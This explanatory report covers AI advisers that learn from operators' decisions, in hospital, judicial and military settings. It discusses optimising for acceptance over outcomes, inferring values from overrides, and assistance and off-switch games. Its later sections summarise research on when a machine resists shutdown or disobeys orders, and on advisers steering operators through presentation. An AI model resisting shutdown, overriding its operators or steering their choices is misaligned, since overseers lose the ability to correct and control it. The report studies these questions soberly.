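# AI advisers that learn from their operators' decisions, and how adviser and operator adapt to each other

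## What it means for an AI adviser to learn from its operator

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends a decision, or supplies information for one, and leaves the decision to a person, called the operator. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a doctor with a medical expert system, a judge with a program that predicts reoffending, and a driver who supervises a partly self-driving car. Developers usually train such a system before it enters service, on data collected and labelled for the purpose, but they can also learn from the operator's decisions. Each time a nurse follows a recommendation or departs from it, the hospital's software can store what she did. Developers can then use the stored decisions to improve the next version, much as makers of coding assistants train on what programmers accept and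 reject in live use. Collecting this data takes little extra work because the nurse has to make the decisions anyway.

Learning from a nurse's decisions is difficult because each one reflects the patient's condition, her own skill and workload, the ward's habits, and the advice she has just read. Whether the adviser improves depends on which of these it learns.

### The decision cycle

Bansal and colleagues describe advised decision-making as a cycle of four steps. The environment supplies a case, the AI suggests an action (possibly a wrong one), the person decides, and the environment returns a reward. The reward depends on the person's action, on the best action, which stays hidden, and on other losses, such as time spent. In this report, x is the case, a is the adviser's advice, d is the operator's decision, and y is the outcome. Each cycle leaves a record (x, a, d, y). The operator overrides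 the advice when d differs from a.

Take an invented hospital ward. The adviser reads a patient's vital signs and notes (x) and recommends either escalating, which means calling a doctor or an emergency team, or continuing to observe (a). The nurse chooses between the two (d). The outcome y is whether the patient deteriorates without help having been called. Suppose that any call costs one unit of staff time, needed or not, that a missed deterioration costs ten units, and that a timely call prevents the harm. If the patient's risk of deteriorating is p, observing costs 10p on average and escalating costs 1. The two are equal at p = 0.10, so the adviser recommends escalation above a risk of 10%. (If a needed call counted as free, the break-even point would be 1/11, or about 9%.)

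With this threshold, the adviser is right to recommend escalation for every patient with a 15% risk, even though 85 of every 100 such patients would have been fine without it. A nurse who remembers that most of the calls were needless is correct, but the adviser may still be working as intended.

In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, players see their reward after every round. On a hospital ward, the outcome may come days later, or never reach the record because the patient has moved to another hospital. Even a recorded outcome shows only what followed the decision the nurse made. If she escalates and the patient then has a quiet night, the escalation may have been unnecessary or it may have worked. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the delay in its record format for the care of chronic illness. Each record holds the patient's state, the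 recommendation, the clinician's response and an outcome observed later, such as blood pressure after 30 days or a hospital admission within 90. The decision d is therefore available immediately in nearly every record, while the outcome y arrives late and is sometimes missing, which makes it tempting to train on d alone.

### Opportunistic learning

Opportunistic learning means learning from decisions that operators already make in their work, without asking them for extra labels or ratings. Lance, Larkin and colleagues (2020) described an earlier military version of the idea in *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*. They proposed training and validating aided target recognition, software that picks out possible targets in an image, with data "from tasks the operator is already doing". They required that collecting the data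 neither harm the soldier's performance nor add any task. They call the risk of stopping to label pictures in a fight potentially catastrophic.

The abstract of an Army talk, posted on the website of DSIAC, a US defence information centre, adds that the sensors should already be in place for other reasons. It contrasts the approach with the usual one, in which staff collect data, discard what is irrelevant, annotate the rest offline, and then train and deploy a new model.

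Tweedell (2022), in *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a set of slides from the Army Research Laboratory, shows how this might work with a rifle. A classifier used motion-sensor readings to sort the soldier's handling of the weapon, with 95% accuracy, into raising it, aiming steadily, tracking a moving target, switching between targets, firing, or none of these. A steady aim suggests that something worth aiming at is in the picture, so the soldier's movements can help the software keep track of a target it would otherwise lose, and can speed up the labelling of images. The 95% figure measures how accurately the classifier recognised the soldier's movements, not whether target recognition improved, and Tweedell leaves the assessment of trade-offs to later work.

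Designers want advisers to learn from operators mostly because operators make decisions all day, while labelled operational data is, according to Lance and colleagues, very limited, slow to create and expensive. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients accepts, modifies or rejects hundreds of recommendations a week. New decisions also reflect current conditions, whereas data from a one-off labelling project goes out of date. Lance and colleagues warn that a trained model can fail when the surroundings, or an adversary's tactics, no longer resemble its training data.

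Operators may also know things that the adviser does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a test for whether a human forecaster has expertise that no algorithm could replicate from the recorded data. It applies the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and finds strong evidence that their decisions use information missing from a common risk score. Physicians can have such information even where the algorithm predicts better than they do, so the finding is a reason to combine the two but does not prove that the physicians should overrule the algorithm.

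*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses, too, often recognise deterioration by intuition rather than from routine vital signs. Some of that intuition shows up in hospital records, because a worried nurse checks and documents more often. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* describes the CONCERN early-warning system, which searches the records for such signs and shows them to the care team.

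Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, measured how much the frequency of nurses' entries adds to a standard score of vital signs. They used 63,285 US intensive-care admissions, of which 5.4% ended in death or involved a cardiac arrest, and predicted those events 12 hours ahead. They scored each model by its F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events caught and runs from 0 to 1. The vital-signs score reached 0.16, the frequency of nurses' entries 0.19, and the two together 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because the vital-signs score was a fixed rule and Wan and colleagues fitted the other two models to data. Nurses may also record more often because a protocol requires it for sicker patients, in which case the frequency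 reflects their own judgement less than it seems to. Even the combined model scored low, and only about one in four of its alarms was correct.

Wan and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of CONCERN across several sites, in which patients on units with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of dying. However, those units received a dashboard and training as well as a model. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* argues more generally that the benefit of such a system may depend on the whole path from measurement to response, not just on the algorithm's accuracy.

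Advising is harder than sensing in one respect. The soldier's aim gives information about the scene in front of the rifle, but the nurse on the hypothetical ward decides after reading the advice, so her decision partly reflects the adviser's own output.

### Predicting the operator, winning acceptance, improving outcomes

An adviser can use the same records for three different aims. It can learn to predict the operator by estimating P(d | x), the probability of each decision given the case. Psychologists have long done this with statistical models and call it policy capturing. The adviser can also learn to win acceptance by choosing the advice a that maximises P(d = a | x, a). Or it can learn to improve outcomes, the only aim that requires y, by choosing the advice that minimises E[C | x, a], where C is the total cost of calls and missed deteriorations.

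Suppose 100 patients on the ward have identical vital signs and a 15% risk of deteriorating. The nurses escalate 20 of them without advice, 10 if advised to observe, and 40 if advised to escalate. Assume for now that the nurses cannot tell which patients will deteriorate. After advice to escalate, the ward makes 40 calls and an average of 9 of the 60 patients under observation deteriorate, for a cost of 40 + 90 = 130. After advice to observe, it makes 10 calls and an average of 13.5 of the other 90 deteriorate, for a cost of 10 + 135 = 145.

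| What the adviser learns | What it goes by | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| To predict the nurse | Nurses observe 80 of 100 without advice | Observe |
| To win acceptance | Nurses accept "observe" 90% of the time, "escalate" 40% | Observe |
| To improve outcomes | "Observe" leads to a cost of 145, "escalate" to 130 | Escalate |

A model that predicts the nurse's decisions doesn't recommend anything by itself, so the table shows what happens if someone presents its predictions as advice. The adviser optimized for acceptance has more than twice the acceptance rate, but the patients are worse off.

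Without that assumption, the nurses might notice confusion or a change of colour that the record does not contain, and the 20 patients they escalate without advice might include 12 of the 15 who would have deteriorated. The unassisted ward's loss would then be 50 units, from 20 calls and 3 missed deteriorations, compared with 100 for escalating all 100 patients. The adviser would do better to leave the nurses alone, or to learn from them what they see. If the nurses had instead picked the 20 blindly, they would have missed 12 deteriorations, for a loss of 140. Both wards would produce the same record of x and d, with 20 patients escalated, 80 observed and identical vital signs. Without outcomes, the data cannot show whether the adviser should copy the nurses or correct them.

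Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with three clinicians who receive the same sound recommendation to start a heart-failure patient on a particular drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he overrides the advice and refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of all recommendations, accepts this one too. The count is two in favour and one against, but only the internist's response is much evidence of the advice's quality. In a larger example, 35 of 50 doctors override the recommendation because they are unsure of their skill, and an adviser that learns from their choices stops making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

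Both examples are hypothetical. The authors work for a company that sells in this market, and they say that validation of the framework is still under way. They propose estimating each clinician's capability separately from the merit of the recommendation, but acknowledge that this is difficult because clinicians do not label their overrides with the reason. The problem exists whether or not this remedy works, because overrides are common. Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Rates that high could mean poor alerts, overworked clinicians or both.

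It would be a mistake to conclude that an adviser has no use for predictions of its operator. Advice that nobody follows changes nothing. The expected cost can be written as

E[C | x, a] = Σ_d P(d | x, a) · E[C | x, a, d],

where the sum runs over the decisions the operator might make. The first factor is a prediction of how the operator will respond to the advice. The trouble begins when a designer keeps this factor and drops the second one, usually because y was missing.

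### Co-adaptation and one-sided personalisation

The calculation above also treats the nurses' responses as fixed, but they will change over months. A nurse who has sat through many needless calls may begin to take the word "escalate" less seriously. If the hospital then retrains the adviser on her decisions, its advice changes and she has to adjust to it again, even if nobody planned this.

van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors*, speak of co-adaptation when two or more partners who work together both alter how they act, or how they picture the task and each other, over the same period. Personalisation is narrower. An adviser that learns which nurse prefers short messages, and shortens them for her, has adapted to an operator whom it treats as constant. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in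 *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a scoping review, call this one-way or one-sided adaptation and set it against the two-way kind. The label in a paper's title is a poor guide to which kind it contains. Kumar and colleagues found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that some studies of "mutual" adaptation were one-sided, among them one of a prosthetic hand that learns to recognise its wearer's muscle signals.

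*Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) reserves the term co-adaptation for changes that happen over seconds to hours and need not last. It uses co-learning for changes over hours to weeks, when the partners set out to learn and the new behaviour persists, and co-evolution for changes over weeks to years. An adviser on a ward passes through all three timescales, so it is more useful here to define co-adaptation broadly, as operator and adviser each changing in response to the other over repeated use.

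It is hard to tell from the reviews how often researchers have studied this. Kumar and colleagues count 69 two-way studies and 5 one-way studies among 82 papers, but they searched for two-way work and included only papers that involved it (their total also shifts between 77 and 82). *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) covers a broader range of studies. Of the 50 works it reviews, 23 involved no adaptation, 8 had only the AI adapting, 12 had only the human adapting, and 7 had both. Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these counts are not estimates for the field either. It may be more telling that only 11 of the 50 observed people and AI beyond a single episode, because a study that stops after one episode cannot show how an operator and an adviser change each other over months of use.

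## Choosing what the operator's decisions may change

Before a hospital trains an adviser on its nurses' decisions, someone has to choose which parts of the adviser those decisions may change. The adviser on the invented ward combines an estimate of each patient's risk with a weight, M (so far 10), for how bad a missed deterioration is relative to a call. The adviser also has a way of presenting its recommendation, an objective (to prevent harm to patients while using a reasonable amount of staff time) and perhaps a few hard limits, such as always recommending escalation when blood pressure falls below a certain value. A learning algorithm could adjust any of these to make the advice fit the nurses' decisions better.

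### Learnable and fixed parts

The risk estimate is the safest part of the adviser to let operators' decisions change, because outcomes can correct it. Suppose the nurses often escalate confused patients, and the developers therefore raise the estimated risk for confusion. Patient records will slowly show whether confused patients do deteriorate more often. Until then, the adviser may be repeating a mistake that the whole ward shares.

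The adviser cannot use outcomes to correct M in the same way. The record can include that a patient deteriorated, but not whether this was ten or twenty times as bad as a needless call, so an adviser could keep a wrong weight for years even if its risk estimates were accurate. There are still reasons to learn the weight from decisions. The hospital's figure may have been a guess, and the designers may not know, as the nurses do, that a call is a greater burden than usual on a night when one doctor covers four wards.

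However, people's decisions may imply weights that nobody would endorse. Singh and colleagues point out that where insurers pay for each service, a doctor who refers a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist, instead of starting the drug himself, brings in billable visits and avoids some liability. An adviser that inferred his values from his referrals would partly be learning the incentives of the payment scheme. A nurse whose managers blame her for missed deteriorations but never for needless calls may act as if M were 20 without believing that it should be. One compromise is to let decisions move M only within a range, say from 8 to 12.5, which keeps the escalation threshold between 8% and 12.5%. Any larger disagreement would go to the people who set the weight.

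The wording, colour and timing of advice affect what an operator decides, so letting an adviser learn how to present its advice carries some risk. A nurse who prefers short messages loses little if she gets them, but an adviser that adjusts its presentation to raise its acceptance rate can end up steering her decisions.

The main argument for a fixed objective is that developers need something to test the learned parts against. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their separate models of the advice's merit and of clinicians' capability, both trained on the same overrides, could settle on any self-consistent answer, including one that reflects a bias the clinicians share. To guard against this, they leave patient outcomes out of the training and use them to check the trained model. If the actions the model rates highest go with worse outcomes in held-back cases, the developers reject the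 model and start again. This check would be worthless if the clinicians' decisions could also redefine what counts as a good outcome. It also depends on working out which outcomes the decisions caused, which Singh and colleagues say is far from automatic.

A fixed objective may leave something out, such as the patients' sleep. "Fixed" should therefore mean that the nurse's decisions cannot change the objective, but the hospital can after discussion. The same should apply to hard limits. A blood-pressure limit still works when the learned parts have gone wrong, but it will be unsuitable for some patients, such as a dying patient who has chosen comfort care. Because the nurse can override the advice, an unsuitable limit results only in an unwanted recommendation. If she overrides it every week, a person should review the limit.

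### Why operators override

An override has at least three possible causes. The operator may have information that the adviser lacks, she may value the possible results differently, or she may have made a mistake. If she has information, the developers should try to add it to the record. If her values differ, they have to decide whose values the adviser should use. If she made a mistake, they should change nothing in the adviser, except perhaps how it explains its advice.

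Research on judges suggests that their overrides of algorithmic advice reflect both knowledge and error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm that advised them. When the researchers gave a model additional information from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately and the worse judges' decisions less accurately. The better judges may therefore have been using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, although the sample is small. The review also reports that some departures from algorithmic advice went with longer sentences for Black defendants, which points to bias. An adviser that treated every override as a correction would learn from the judges' errors and biases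 as well as their knowledge.

Singh and colleagues divide overrides more finely and assign an update to each type:

| Why the clinician overrides | What the developers should update |
|---|---|
| She has information about the patient that is not in the record | The record, by adding the missing information |
| She has the same information and disagrees | The model of which actions are good |
| She agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; they leave the case out of the training data |
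| A local protocol requires something else | The description of the setting |
| She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The model of clinicians' capability |

Only one of the five types of override should directly change the adviser's estimate of which action is better, but the software has to infer each override's type.

### Inferring values from noisy choices

Most methods for this inference assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes do not, and that they err less often when more is at stake. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one assumption can cover many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrating a task to switching off a robot. Their method needs two ingredients. One is the set C of options from which the person chose, and the other is a "grounding" ψ, which translates each option into what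 would then happen. The probability that she chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward, meaning how good the result is by her own standards, and the sum runs over all the options in C. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always chooses the best. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal description of someone who settles for a result that is, on average, within some margin of the best. An observer who sees her choice can then use Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible r by the probability that r gives to her choice.

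When someone switches off a robot, for example, she chooses between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing the button stops the robot where it is, and doing nothing lets it carry out its plan, so pressing the button is evidence that the plan was worse than stopping. An override can be evidence in the same way. But nobody records which options the person had, and the observer may get them wrong, as Jeon and colleagues point out. If the only doctor was in surgery, the nurse who "chose" to observe had no alternative, so her decision is not evidence about M. If she decided to look again in 15 minutes and the software stored this as "observe", the adviser will underestimate her concern.

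On the ward, escalating costs 1 and observing costs the risk times M on average. With β = 1 and two options, the formula becomes

P(escalate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(risk × M − 1))).

Suppose that the adviser estimates a patient's risk at 8% and, using M = 10, recommends observation, but the nurse escalates. She does the same for two more patients at 8%. Suppose also that three explanations were equally likely beforehand: she shares the hospital's weight but escalated by mistake, she uses M = 20, or she uses M = 10 but saw signs in these patients that put their risk at 20%.

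| Explanation | Chance of escalating each time | Probability after three overrides | The same, if the adviser leaves out hidden signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips (M = 10, risk 8%) | 45% | 12% | 25% |
| Higher weight (M = 20, risk 8%) | 65% | 36% | 75% |
| Hidden signs (M = 10, risk 20%) | 73% | 52% | not considered |

The third column is the cube of each chance (0.091, 0.269 and 0.391) divided by the total of the cubes, 0.751. With all three explanations available, the overrides raise the probability that M = 20 only from 33% to 36%, so they are very weak evidence about the nurse's values. An adviser that cannot represent hidden signs starts with a 50% probability that M = 20 and ends with 75%. If it then adopts M = 20, it halves its escalation threshold from 10% to 5% for every patient on the ward.

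More data of the same kind would make this worse. After ten such overrides, the adviser without hidden signs would assign a 97% probability to M = 20. It would do better if it also counted the patients at 8% for whom the nurse followed the advice, because a nurse who used M = 20 would escalate about 65% of all patients at 8%.

The calculation also depends on β. If β were 5, so that the nurse rarely made slips, the probability of slips after three overrides would fall from 12% to 1%. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the person is somewhat mistaken about the objective or somewhat more random than the observer assumes. The learned reward then has a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. When the assumed level of randomness is wrong, the resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches do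 little harm.

### What decisions alone cannot show

The table left out the possibility that the nurse uses M = 10 but wrongly believes the risk is 20%, perhaps because a similar patient died last week. This explanation also gives a 73% chance of escalating each time. No number of these decisions could show whether the nurse sees real signs or imagines them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all her biases. Someone who knows her behaviour π in every situation still knows only that p(R) = π. For any R, some planner produces π, such as the one that outputs π whatever the reward is. The nurse may want to protect her patients and be fairly good at it,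 but every decision she will ever make would also fit her wanting them to come to harm and being consistently bad at bringing it about, or wanting nothing and acting from habit.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the explanation that the nurse is malevolent and incompetent is about as simple as the one that she means well. Some empty explanations, such as that she wants to do exactly what she does, are among the simplest of all. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, though they support this with examples rather than a proof. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that makes the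 sensible explanation the shortest.

An adviser therefore needs assumptions that do not come from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The calculation for the ward relied on several: that a missed deterioration is bad, that each call counts as a loss of one unit, and that the nurse is more likely to choose the option that is better by her own standards. The theorem leaves such calculations usable, but their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. This is another reason to fix the objective, because a hospital that writes it down at least states its main normative assumption openly.

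How much an assumption helps depends on what it fixes. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, fixed the goal and inferred the person's limitations. Their simulated users had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, and walk to the matching exit, and they forgot the object at different rates. The users acted sensibly on what they remembered, so a forgetful one would go back to check. An algorithm was given the maze and the form of the memory problem, and it estimated how forgetful each user was from their moves. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, although along the way it had trouble telling some rates apart because they led to similar moves. An assistant using these estimates learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind the moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go. The simulated users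 were built from the same kind of model that the algorithm assumed, so the experiment does not show that the method would work on a nurse, whose memory and goals nobody knows in advance.

Researchers can also assume something about the person's errors. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning their task and assumes only that, over time, they do about as well as the best fixed way of acting. An observer can then learn which action they prefer in each situation, but not, in general, how strongly they prefer it. On the ward, if a newly qualified nurse comes to prefer escalation at 8%, her M must be above 12.5, but it could be 13 or 100. The noisy-choice formula also lets the observer estimate the reward itself, with bounds on the error, because it assumes that people make a mistake more often when it matters less to them. The paper notes that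 this formula is unrealistic about human limits, since a person would need to know the value of every option exactly to follow it.

Another approach is to observe people on tasks where the right answer is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends this because inference from behaviour can be very fragile when the model of the person is wrong. A hospital could give its nurses simulated patients whose signs are all in the record, so that nurses could not base an override on signs missing from it. The hospital could then measure how often each nurse errs before interpreting her decisions on the ward. She may behave differently with real patients, however.

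Outcomes and questions can separate explanations that decisions cannot. Suppose the record shows which calls were needed. About 20% of the patients whom the nurse escalated should have needed one if the signs were real, and about 8% if she imagined them. It would take about 40 escalated patients, on average, for the outcomes to favour real signs by 20 to 1. It is quicker for the software to ask the nurse whether she noticed anything that is not in the record. If nurses answer correctly 90% of the time, a single "yes" raises the table's probability of hidden signs from 52% to 91%. The answer does not show that she was right about what the signs meant, and asking gives up a little of the advantage of opportunistic learning, because she has to stop and answer. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) takes the idea further with an assistant that keeps a list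 of possible goals in ordinary language, each with a probability, and updates it during a conversation. People can then state goals that the designers did not think of, whereas the adviser on the ward can only choose among explanations that someone has already given it.

### When to defer to the operator

An adviser that only makes recommendations always defers to the nurse in one sense, because she decides. Whether it should defer becomes a question if the hospital lets the software page the emergency team by itself. The same question arises when the nurse tells the adviser, for example, not to alert her to risks below 10%, but it infers from her decisions that she would be better off with those alerts.

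*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) provides the standard mathematical description, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to learn this by watching and interacting with her. Its objective, to maximize the human's reward, can stay fixed while it learns what that reward is, provided that the objective refers to what people want and does not try to list it.

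Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small game of this kind to ask when a robot should let a human stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow or prevent it. If U is the value of the action to her and π(U) is the probability that she allows it, the benefit of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

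Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0).

If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. If she makes mistakes, whether Δ is positive depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

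In the earlier example of 100 patients with a 15% risk, an adviser that can page the team itself would save 50 units by paging for everyone rather than observing everyone. If it instead proposes each call and waits for the nurse to decide, the saving is 100 units with perceptive nurses, who notice signs missing from the record, and 10 with nurses who pick patients blindly. Per patient, Δ is 0.5 with the perceptive nurses and −0.4 with the others. Whether the adviser should wait therefore depends on which kind of nurse it works with, and, as before, it cannot tell which from the record of decisions.

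Later work shows that the case for deference can easily fail. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who cares about two things she cannot rank, such as a patient's safety and a dying patient's wish for peace. If the software forces her to choose, her choices will look like errors, even though she is fully rational. A machine certain of the objective would then treat her as unreliable and never defer to her.

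Private information can also lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown, a finding summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025). *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that the machine can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. Hospitals buy advisers because their observations do add something, but an adviser that shows the nurse its evidence as well as its recommendation comes closer to meeting that condition.

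The argument against always deferring is that people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and may do something else. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features of each action, and only she knows the weights. Her orders are noisy and follow a formula like the one above. The robot estimates the weights from her orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If its model of her is correct and it averages over all the weights that remain possible, its expected reward is at least as high as that of a robot that always obeys, and higher if she sometimes errs. The less rational she is, the more it eventually gains over the obedient robot, although it learns from her more slowly.

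This advantage can disappear when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about obeyed too rarely, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few, and that robots should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable. These results come from simulated people with simple rewards, but the reason for them also applies to advisers, because their models of their operators will leave things out too.

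The adviser that ignored hidden signs fails in the same way. Suppose that among 100 patients with a recorded risk of 8%, 20 have visible signs and a true risk of 20%, while the other 80 have a risk of 5%. With M = 10, observing everyone gives an average loss of 80 units. A nurse who escalates only the 20 patients with signs makes 20 calls and misses 4 deteriorations on average, for a loss of 60. After wrongly learning M = 20 from her overrides, the adviser recommends escalating everyone. Following that recommendation would give a loss of 100, leaving patients and staff worse off than before the adviser had learned anything.

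Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, accept that a machine may sometimes be right to decline an order, but they add that operators should be able to reject the refusal when the machine is wrong. It is unclear how far anyone can compute the ideal balance. Earlier experiments with assistance games used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which scaled the games up to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *The Oversight Game* reports that the AssistanceZero assistant was effective in that environment, which is set in the building game Minecraft. But *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best joint strategy is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing.

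Milli and colleagues suggest a more modest test that a developer could run before letting an adviser depart from instructions. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks, for each order separately, whether its best estimate of the person's preferences from that order would have led it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, a test on the first ten orders recovered much of the performance that robots with missing features had lost, and did not reduce performance when the model was adequate.

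On the ward, a single decision would reveal little, because some value of M can explain almost any one choice. Pairs of decisions are more useful because they can conflict. A nurse who escalates a patient at 4% and observes another at 12% on the same night would need an M above 25 for the first and below 8.3 for the second. One such pair may be a slip, but if there are many, the developers should look for what she is seeing before they let her decisions change the weight.

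## Learning from decisions made in training

Hospitals, airlines and navies have their staff practise on simulated cases, and developers can use the decisions staff make in this training to build the first version of an adviser. Staff make these decisions before the adviser exists, so its advice cannot have influenced them. Because the cases are simulated, a wrong decision harms nobody. The usual method is policy capturing, which uses statistics to predict an operator's decisions.

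### Policy capturing step by step

Armstrong's *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001), a review for forecasters, gives practical advice on each step. The developers first choose which features of a case the model will use. On the invented ward, they would ask several nurses what they look at, and add anything that might influence nurses without their noticing. Armstrong's example is an interviewer who believes she is judging job skills but also responds to candidates' height and accent. The developers would then shorten the list, because regression studies can seldom handle more than about five features.

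Next, the nurses decide a set of cases. Armstrong suggests at least 20 simulated cases, or more than 100 real ones. Real patients who breathe fast usually have a fast heart rate too, so it is hard to tell from their records which of the two a nurse responds to. A simulator can present one without the other. He would study at least five, and perhaps ten, of the experts with the best results.

The developers then fit a model. A linear model gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up. For a yes-or-no decision, logistic regression turns the total s into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Suppose that

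s = −3 + 2 × (fast breathing) + 2 × (confusion),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The model then predicts that the nurse will escalate 5% of patients with neither sign, 27% of those with one, and 73% of those with both.

A decision tree is instead a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. It can easily represent the decisions of a nurse who worries about confusion only when it is new. In the linear model above, confusion adds 2 to the total for every patient, including one who has had dementia for years.

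The fourth step is to test the model on cases it was not fitted to. When they have few cases, developers often use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They should compare the model's score with that of a program that always predicts the more common decision. If nurses choose to observe 80 of every 100 patients, a program that always predicts observation is right 80% of the time.

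Finally, the software compares the model's predictions with the nurse's new decisions and tells her when they differ. A mismatch may mean that she made a mistake, but, like any override, it may also mean that she has information the model lacks.

### Why a model of a judge can do better than the judge

Judgmental bootstrapping means fitting a model to an expert's judgements and using its predictions in place of the expert's own. Although the model learns only from the expert, it was more accurate than the experts in eight of the 11 studies that Armstrong reviewed, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. In one of the 11 studies, 98 psychology students predicted the grades of 110 people starting graduate school, and each student's model predicted better than the student did. In five of the studies, the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same cases. This matters less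 than usual because they fitted the models to the experts' judgements but scored them against actual outcomes.

A model trained on a person's decisions can be more accurate than that person because it is more consistent. Suppose a nurse estimates the risk of simulated patients. Her estimates are 4 percentage points too high on average and vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, depending on how tired she is and whom she saw last. Her mean squared error is 4² + 6² = 52. A regression fitted to many of her estimates averages out most of the variation, so its mean squared error is close to 4² = 16, but its estimates are still 4 points too high on average.

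This calculation assumes that the record contains everything relevant, as it can in a simulator. Suppose that on the real ward, signs missing from the record move patients' true risks up or down with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that the nurse reads those signs correctly. Her error stays at 52, but the model's rises to 16 + 8² = 80. In general, the model does better only if the nurse's inconsistency adds more error than her extra information removes. Armstrong notes that in some of the studies the experts seemed to have more information than the model, but the gain from consistency still appeared to outweigh it.

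The systematic errors that remain can be large. In a study Hughes published in 1917, experts judged 500 ears of seed corn. They largely agreed with one another, and a model predicted their ratings closely, but its predictions were only weakly related to the eventual yield because the experts gave too much weight to ear length. The model did worse than the experts in only one study, which covered 116 interviewers of Israeli conscripts. The interviewers' ratings correlated at 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for the models' ratings. Interviewers rated independent-minded conscripts higher, although Armstrong sees no reason why independence should predict good discipline, and the models applied this mistake to every conscript.

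Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, ran a larger test and found smaller gains. They asked 1,440 online workers in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in each month for cities around the world, then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city. Workers without any other help were wrong by 16.1°F on average, and the curves reduced this by only 0.75°F, or about 5%. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, with no clear gain for American cities. Smoothing can correct an estimate for May that is out of line with April and June, but not a consistent error such as treating January as winter in Sydney. These workers were not experts, so the gain may be a different size for nurses or pilots.

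### The Cognitive Shadow studies

The Cognitive Shadow is the best-documented attempt to turn policy capturing into a working adviser. The Canadian research arm of the defence company Thales developed the prototype and has tested it with Université Laval in Quebec. The system fits several kinds of model to an operator's decisions, chooses the best or combines them, and alerts the operator when a new decision differs from the one it predicted.

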